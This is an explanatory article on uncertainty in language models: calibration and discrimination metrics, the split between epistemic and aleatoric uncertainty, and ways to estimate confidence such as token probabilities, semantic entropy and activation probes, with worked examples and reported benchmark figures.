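# How language and vision-language models express uncertainty: confidence, abstention and the faithfulness of reasoning traces

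## What a language model produces and what can be uncertain about it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so it matters whether the output signals doubt. A model can state a confidence, a number or phrase meant to give the chance that its answer is correct. It can hedge with a word like "probably". It can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks knowledge or evidence, rather than because the request is harmful. Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, which is working written before the answer, and readers tend to look for doubt there too.

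### From probabilities to an answer

Models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The software adds the drawn token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

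Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the network assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Canberra", 0.20 to "Sydney" and 0.10 to "Melbourne" at $T = 1$. Someone who asks ten times will get Canberra about seven times, and the chance of getting it all ten times is under 3%. Setting $T = 0.5$ squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. In this limit, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token.

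The 0.70 is the probability of the next piece of text, which is not quite the same as the probability that the answer is correct. Some of the remaining probability can go to other phrasings of the same fact, such as "the city of" followed by Canberra. Such a number can be read as the chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

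Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time, but adding 4 + 4 first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the scores behind one user's answer depend slightly on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main cause. It rejects the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since the calculations inside a language model give identical results when the whole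 batch is identical. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, describes the same combination of rounding and batching.

The rounding differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are nearly tied as the most probable. There, they can change which token is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. This can happen at many points in a long reasoning trace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a small rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

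### Training, traces and added evidence

Developers first train the network on a large body of text, a stage they call pretraining. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that came next more probable. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. The network will probably retain a date that appears on thousands of pages but may not retain one that appears on a single page.

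Later training stages shape how the model responds to requests. One of them, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, comes up often in work on uncertainty. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer the developers have. A checking program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't, and training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. In the basic version, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

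A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through rewards of this kind, to write a long trace before it answers. The trace consists of ordinary sampled tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so writing out intermediate steps can help the model reach an answer. But the reward depends only on the final answer. It does not require the trace to be faithful, that is, to reflect what the model actually used to reach that answer.

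A language model can use information from its input as well as from its weights. In retrieval, a search system finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the input with the question. The passages may not contain the information needed to answer the question, but the model will produce a continuation either way. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input. One part of the network converts them into lists of numbers, which the language part processes alongside the question's tokens. The model still outputs text one token at a time, so it can fluently describe something the picture doesn't show.

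### Looking inside the network

The network turns input tokens into output scores layer by layer, computing many intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations differ with every input. Researchers also examine them directly, because the text of an answer or a reasoning trace may not accurately reflect how the model produced the answer.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the model's answer is correct, from the model's activations. To train one, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand questions and label each set by whether the model answered correctly. If the probe then predicts correctness on new questions, the activations carry information about it. But this doesn't establish that the model uses that information to produce its answer.

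To learn whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs. The direction is often the average difference between two sets of activations. They then check whether the model's behaviour changes, for instance whether it abstains more often. Adding a large enough direction may put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

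Patching is more surgical. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The same technique goes by the names causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) has a worked example that takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", continues with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
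2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position the researcher swaps in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output of the third run moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the output doesn't change, the information is elsewhere or the model has a second copy of it. A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers repeat it across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. They also combine patching with probes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes how Marks and Tegmark used patching to locate where a model represents the truth of statements, then studied those places with probes.

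### Five reasons for doubt

What should the doubt be about? Take an invented ferry, the *Marta Lind*, which runs between two ports several times a day.

- The model lacks the fact. "In what year did the shipyard launch the *Marta Lind*?" A register holds the year, but the weights did not retain it. A search might help. Failing that, the model should decline or mark its guess as a guess.
- The supplied evidence lacks it. A user pastes in the ferry's timetable and asks how many passengers the ship holds, going by that document alone. The timetable lists departures and nothing else. The weights may well contain the right number, and the document still doesn't.
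- Nobody knows. "How many people will board the noon crossing a year from today?" The best available reply is an estimate with a range.
- The question is ambiguous. "When does the *Marta Lind* get in?" There are two ports and several crossings, so the model should ask which one the user means, or answer for each.
- The question rests on a false premise. "Why did the *Marta Lind* sink in 1987?" The ship never sank, and the useful reply is to point that out.

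A model may present a gap in its training text as a fact about the world. If the text never mentioned a particular ferry, the model may reply that no such ship exists. This is premise denial, a claim the model has no grounds to make. Answers can also vary when the model isn't in doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal will do, so probability spreads over many tokens and repeated runs disagree, though every answer may be right. Methods that treat disagreement as uncertainty will wrongly flag the model as unsure.

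### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians have an older distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing itself, which more information can't reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability, just as for the coin. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no information would let them predict how a fair coin will land.

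The usual mathematical version uses entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals one bit for an even choice between two answers. Let $Y$ be the answer, $x$ the question, and $\theta$ any account of the world that the evidence so far leaves open:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

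The epistemic term is the mutual information between $\theta$ and $Y$, which measures how much learning $\theta$ would tell us about $Y$. For a coin that everyone accepts as fair, there is only one candidate for $\theta$, and it leaves the outcome open, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. For "kichwa", there are two candidates for $\theta$, one per meaning, and each leaves no doubt about $Y$, so the whole bit is epistemic. The total is one bit in both cases, so a listener who hears only "50%" can't tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

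The formula is hard to apply to language models because a deployed model is a single set of weights. If that set counts as the only $\theta$, the epistemic term is zero and the formula treats all uncertainty as aleatoric, even uncertainty about a launch year that the model failed to retain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't separate the two kinds either. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that variation between sampled answers has both aleatoric and epistemic sources.

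Some of the ferry questions fit the old division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the launch year is epistemic. Uncertainty about next year's passenger count is mostly aleatoric, as it is for tomorrow's temperature, the example in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024). The number of gulls that followed the ship on its first crossing is harder to classify, because it is a fixed number with no chance left in it, yet no one will ever recover it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that the dichotomy conflates where an uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it, which the gull example seems to me to illustrate.

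The gulls are a case where the answers come apart.

 Ignorance is the source, and no further information will cure it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example in which all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the question is about another region, where a single hidden bit determines the label. No amount of data from the first region reveals the bit, but one observation from the second does. Under the standard formula this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet it doesn't fit the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible with more training data". Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data one may collect. In the timetable example, the ferry's capacity can be learned from its technical specification but not from more timetables.

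The labels are least reliable for ambiguous prompts. The 2025 survey classifies these prompts under aleatoric uncertainty, yet one clarifying question can remove the doubt. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use the request "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. The uncertainty is irreducible if the conversation is held fixed at that point but reducible if the model may ask a question back, so the label depends on when the model stops asking. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already warned that the distinction holds only relative to a chosen setting.

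Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, respond by giving ambiguity its own term. Let $Z$ be what the user really means, $p$ the true distribution of answers given the question as written, and $q$ the model's distribution. With a logarithmic score, the model's expected loss on question $x$ is

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid Z, x)}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; Z \mid x)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{KL(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

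where $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ is the extra loss that arises because $q$ differs from $p$. Suppose the user who asks when the ferry gets in is equally likely to mean either port, and the ship always reaches one at 10:00 and the other at 14:00. The specification term is then one bit and the residual term zero, so asking "which port?" removes all the doubt that the question itself creates. A better model shrinks only the epistemic term. What remains after both remedies is the residual term, and only abstention avoids that. Vashurin and colleagues treat a partly masked image in the same way, with the complete image in the role of $Z$, though a user may be unable to supply the hidden part. In practice nobody has $p$ or the distribution of $Z$, and both need estimating.

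None of these terms fits a false premise well. The model's weights may contain the ferry's whole history, in which case the problem is the question and not a missing fact. The closest term is perhaps what *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables and categories of an analysis are adequate.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the two-way division is too crude for language models and that uncertainty should be sorted by source instead. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the old terms as a quick way to convey a method's purpose, provided that its designers then define what they mean by them. Sorting by source is more practical for question answering because the source indicates how to respond. A model can search for a missing fact, ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, or correct a false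 premise.

A single confidence number conveys none of that, and a fluent answer may express no doubt. We therefore need to ask how models come to express doubt in their output and what kind of training leads them to do so. When a model writes out its reasoning, we also need to ask whether that text shows what produced the answer. And because a model can decline to answer too often or too rarely, we need a way to test whether it declines at the right times.

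## Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways to check whether a model's confidence numbers are any good. Let $c$ be the confidence attached to an answer, between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that 70% of the answers given at 70% are correct. Its confidence discriminates if correct answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. Calibration depends on the size of the numbers and discrimination only on their order, so a model can have either without the other. Statisticians knew this from weather forecasting. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a paper of 1982, considers a forecaster who gives a chance of rain each day. If he always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, he is calibrated, but his forecasts never tell anyone which days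 to carry an umbrella.

### Two models, ten questions

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to its six correct answers and 0.5 to its four wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ out of $N$:

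$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins, and its ECE is $0.6 \times |1 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0 - 0.5| = 0.26$.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and bins below it are overconfident. Model A has a single point on the diagonal. Model B has one point slightly above it, at (0.9, 1), and one far below, at (0.5, 0). The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

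AUROC measures discrimination. With $c^+$ the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and $c^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC in terms of bets. For each pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, you bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is the share of bets you win. There are 24 such pairs here. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Model B gives the correct answer higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

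Model B is more useful to someone who can look up doubtful answers, because checking the four marked 0.5 catches every error, while model A's scores don't show which answers to check. But B's scores are misleading if taken at face value. They add up to 7.4 expected correct answers when there are six, and a person who pays 40 cents on each answer marked 0.5, to receive a dollar if it is correct, loses all four bets.

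Even advocates of calibration can confuse it with discrimination. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine model releases. They argue that developers should publish these figures because, if two models are both right 90% of the time, the better one is the one whose confidence helps identify its errors. But a model with that accuracy that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is calibrated by their definition, even though its confidence doesn't help identify errors. The benefit they describe comes from discrimination, which they later rate as less useful for deployment than calibration.

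### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A's Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$, and Model B's is $(6 \times 0.1^2 + 4 \times 0.5^2)/10 = 0.106$. Lower scores are better, so B ranks above A, the reverse of their ranking by ECE.

It also rewards honesty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected score is

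$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when only an honest forecast gets the best expected result. Plain distance fails this test. At $p = 0.7$, an honest 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, while an exaggerated 1.0 has 0.30. ECE fails it too, since B could cut its ECE from 0.26 to 0 by attaching 0.6 to everything and throwing away what it knows. Its Brier score would then rise from 0.106 to 0.24.

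Grouping the answers by confidence splits the Brier score into three terms. With $a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

The split is exact when all answers in a group share one confidence value. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and a higher value is better. The last term depends only on how often the model is right.

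| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.106 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.24 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.106 |

The base-rate term makes it risky to compare the scores of models that differ in accuracy. A third model that always states 0.9 and gets nine of ten right scores 0.09, which is better than B's score, even though the third model's AUROC is 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations. Two language models answering the same questions don't quite meet that condition, because each is forecasting whether its own answers are right.

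### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each confidence with a corrected one, using a function fitted to answers whose correctness is known. For Model B, the function could map 0.9 to 1 and 0.5 to 0, which would reduce both ECE and Brier score to 0 on these ten questions, though a real fit would need many more. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, so the function can only map them all to the same value, and 0.6 is already the best one. Separating A's right answers from its wrong ones would require more information about the questions.

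Guo and colleagues made recalibration a standard topic for neural networks when they found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident. They compared several remedies:

- Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy.
- Platt scaling computes $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the network's raw score, $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities, and $a$ and $b$ come from held-out data.
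- Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one fitted number, the $T$ of the softmax formula.

Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network classifying images into 100 categories, without changing the top-ranked category for any image. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.49%.

The right correction depends on the error. Temperature scaling would fail on B's bare confidence numbers because a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero, and zero divided by any $T$ is still zero. Platt scaling can change that score because it adds an offset $b$. Any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the confidences in the same order.

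A pair similar to A and B appears in real data. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper mainly about using the Brier score as a training reward, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of assigning confidence to one model's answers to questions with supplied paragraphs. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly. A probe on its activations had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55, while the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The probe also had the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.36, but a constant confidence of 0.63 would have done slightly better, at 0.23. The token probabilities look worse as they stand, but recalibration could probably make them more useful than the probe.

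### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all of B's answers fall into one wide bin, their average confidence is 0.74 and their accuracy is 0.6, so ECE drops from 0.26 to 0.14. If B had used confidences of 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, instead of 0.9 and 0.5, ECE would be 0.24 with two bins but 0 with one, because underconfidence on the right answers would cancel overconfidence on the wrong ones.

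Small samples can inflate expected calibration error (ECE), even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a simulated model states a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and each answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. On ten questions, it gets exactly six right only about a quarter of the time, and its ECE averages 0.12. On a thousand questions, the average falls to about 0.012. If slight differences in confidence put each of the ten answers in its own bin, ECE is about 0.48, because the accuracy in each bin can only be 0 or 1.

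Published ECE figures are hard to compare because papers use different numbers of bins. Guo and colleagues used fifteen, and Damani and colleagues used ten. The Brier score needs no bins, but its decomposition does, and bins with few predictions inflate both the reliability and resolution terms.

### Scores of recent models

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on research mathematics. The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, gave a probability for each, and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or faultily worded. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 (10.3%), compared with an average stated probability of 61.7%. ECE was 0.513 and AUROC was 0.714. The Brier score was 0.351,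 whereas stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

The published confidence bands allow the Brier score to be decomposed into reliability of about 0.267, resolution of 0.010 and base-rate uncertainty of 0.093. Nearly all the avoidable loss is miscalibration, but removing it would leave a Brier score of about 0.083, barely better than the 0.093 from predicting 10.3% for every problem. The confidence ranking still helps in choosing which problems to work on, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of these figures could easily change in a repeat. Some problems also had similar proofs, and the design excluded every problem the model rated below 0.5.

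In ordinary question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like Model A, but with a constant confidence that is too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that on its "clean" questions, the model's 123 answers in the top confidence band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. On its "buried" questions, 118 of 123 answers still fell in that band, and 81.4% of those were correct. Recalibration could lower the stated confidence from 98% to about 82%, but it would still give a reader little help in finding the wrong answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores and was close to calibrated on the clean questions.

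ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to fifteen somewhat older models. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the fifteen did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came top with 0.103 each. The paper calls Opus the best calibrated and Gemini the most accurate, and takes this as evidence that calibration and accuracy diverge. That pair is weak evidence, since the two scores agree to three decimals and the Brier score measures more than calibration.

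### Calibration within topics and groups

Suppose five of Model A's ten questions were about geography and five about maritime law, and it got all five geography questions right but only one law question. Its overall ECE is still 0, but a user who asks only about law sees 60% confidence on answers that are right 20% of the time. Calibration can also differ between groups of users, for instance if the model is less accurate in one language but no less confident. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' data, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that only someone who had been present could answer.

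Correcting confidence separately for each topic would give A's geography answers a confidence of 1.0 and its law answers 0.2. This would also give A some discrimination, because the topic label adds information. One could keep dividing the questions, by period or by wording, with no natural place to stop. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because one can always put an imperfect predictor's errors in a group of their own. For Model A, that group is its four wrong answers, where its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is zero.

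Dawid rules out such a group by limiting how the test days are chosen. A forecaster can be tested on any set of days, provided the tester picks each day using only information available before that day's weather. This condition allows a test on the law questions but not on A's errors alone, since nobody could pick those out in advance.

### What "70% likely" means for one answer

A model answers with 70% confidence that the shipyard launched the *Marta Lind*, the ferry from the earlier examples, in 1974. That year is already either right or wrong, so we need to say what the 70% refers to.

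On the reference-class reading, a stated confidence of 70% means that 70% of similar answers are correct, but it is unclear which answers count as similar. The model's accuracy might be 70% over all answers it gives at 70% confidence, 50% over answers about launch years and 30% over answers about the launch years of small ferries. An answer about a small ferry's launch year, given at 70% confidence, belongs to all three classes. Hu objects to applying a group's frequency to an individual merely because the individual belongs to the group. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest class contains only the answer itself, and its frequency is 0 or 1. Dawid considers a proposal to use only days that are identical in all relevant respects, but doubts that forecasters would agree on which days those are.

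On the limited-information reading, 70% is how strongly the available information supports the answer. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) recalls President Obama describing the intelligence on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either in the compound or not, so the figure reflected the limited evidence Obama's advisers had. Damani and colleagues apply this reading to a written answer. They note that the objective probability that it is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain.

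This makes the probability depend on what information a person has. Someone who can check the shipping register doesn't need the 70% estimate. The probability also depends on limits on computation. Whether 7,919 is prime follows from arithmetic, so a reasoner with unlimited time wouldn't need a probability. Dawid concludes that a given set of information more or less determines the individual probability, but that typically nobody can compute it.

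A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is not evidence that it is calibrated. Dawid proves that a forecaster who learns the outcomes as he goes, and whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, however poor his record so far. To check whether he is right, someone has to count outcomes over a group of forecasts, and so must again choose the group. In the ferry example, a sensible choice is the narrowest class that the user could have picked out without knowing whether the answer was right, provided it contains enough past answers to give a stable frequency. If the model's answers about launch years have been right half the time when it stated 70% confidence, the user should give this answer a 50% chance of being right.

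## Where a confidence estimate can come from

A model can state how confident it is (what that number measures is covered in the next section), and software can also compute a confidence from other things the model produces. The five common sources differ most in the access to the model they need. A company that uses a model through an API, a paid connection to someone else's servers, may receive only text.

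| Source | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Output probabilities | Almost none | How probable this exact wording is |
| P(True) | Probability of one output token | One short run, or several with sampled alternatives | How strongly the model labels the answer true |
| Agreement between samples | Text | One to ten or more extra answers | How much the answer varies between runs |
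| Probe | Activations, plus graded answers for training | Almost none once trained | Whatever in the activations goes with being correct |
| Trace features | Text of the reasoning trace | Almost none | How much the working hedges, checks or rambles |

### Token probabilities

The probability of the answer is the estimate that requires the least extra computation, since the software already computes it while producing the answer. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer, and a full sentence scores lower than a single word with the same content. The usual correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean.

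Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes an eight-token sentence giving the year in which the shipyard launched the *Marta Lind*. Seven tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the year has 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.91, but the bare answer "1974" would have scored 0.5. Most APIs for frontier models also don't offer token probabilities, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes from Experience*.

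### P(True)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used token probabilities in another way. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (a) true or (b) false. They used the probability of the token "a" as the confidence estimate and called it P(True). Because the wording of the answer is already fixed, the number of other ways to phrase it affects this estimate much less.

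Some versions first sample several answers and list them in the prompt alongside the one being evaluated, so P(True) then needs about as much compute as the sampling methods below. In every version, the same weights produce and evaluate the answer, so a misconception in them can lead both to a wrong answer and to a high P(True) for it.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

If a model answers a question ten times and gives the same answer seven times, 0.7 is a natural confidence. This measure is called self-consistency. It works well when answers are numbers or option letters, because software can easily tell whether two of them match. Sentences are harder. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with them by comparing meanings:

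1. Ask the model the same question several times, at temperature 1. They used ten samples, and a separate low-temperature answer as the one to be scored.
2. Take each sample in turn and compare it with the first member of every existing cluster. A language model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other, given the question. If the entailment holds in both directions, the sample joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
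3. Add up the probabilities of the samples in each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over clusters.

With $p_k$ for the rescaled probability of cluster $k$, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A discrete variant replaces $p_k$ with the share of samples in the cluster, so it needs only text. Suppose that ten answers about the ferry's launch year fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, for 1974, 1976 and 1971. Then

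$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten answers fall into one cluster, the entropy is 0. Ten different years would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

Entropy over exact wordings counts differences in phrasing as uncertainty. A second model might answer 1974 all ten times but write "1974" four times, "In 1974" three times and "It was 1974" three times. Counted as three different answers, these give an entropy of 1.09 nats, so this model looks less certain than the one whose answers were split among three years. Clustering by meaning puts all ten together, and the entropy drops to 0. Token probabilities have the same flaw, because they mix the choice of fact with the choice of phrasing.

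Clustering can also introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Averaged over the 30 combinations, AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.687 for a probe on the final activations. The discrete variant of semantic entropy did about as well as the full version. These models are now old, and the researchers noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be different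 today.

The discrete variant of semantic entropy doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires multiple samples. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, remove the need for multiple samples by predicting semantic entropy from the activations of a single run, so they require access to those activations.

### How much more samples help

Each extra sample from a reasoning model is another long trace, so it matters how quickly the benefit levels off. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. They compared self-consistency with the model's stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, and with an equal-weight mix of the two. The AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks, were:

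| | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and the stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals differed most in how they ranked answers when there were few samples, which is when combining them helped most.

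Their conclusion that agreement never overtakes stated confidence within eight samples is true of the averages in the table, but not of every task. At eight samples, agreement was ahead in law (0.668 against 0.594), narrowly ahead in physics and engineering, and well ahead on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though the AIME set has only 60 questions.

### Probes on activations

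Probes need labelled answers and access to activations, but then cost almost nothing to run. They can even produce an estimate before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, saved the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and graded the result. They then took the average activation over questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and over those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The score for a new question with activation $h$ is its position along the line between the two averages:

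$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so it would need recalibration before anyone read it as one.

They trained on trivia questions and tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC on new trivia questions was between 0.73 and 0.83. The same direction also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88) and on simple sums (0.78 to 0.86). It was weaker on Olympic medal winners (0.59 to 0.77) and close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (0.50 to 0.60). They describe the GSM8K result as a failure on mathematical reasoning. Since the direction worked on simple sums, the problem may be that word problems take several steps, which the activations at the end of the question can't yet reflect.

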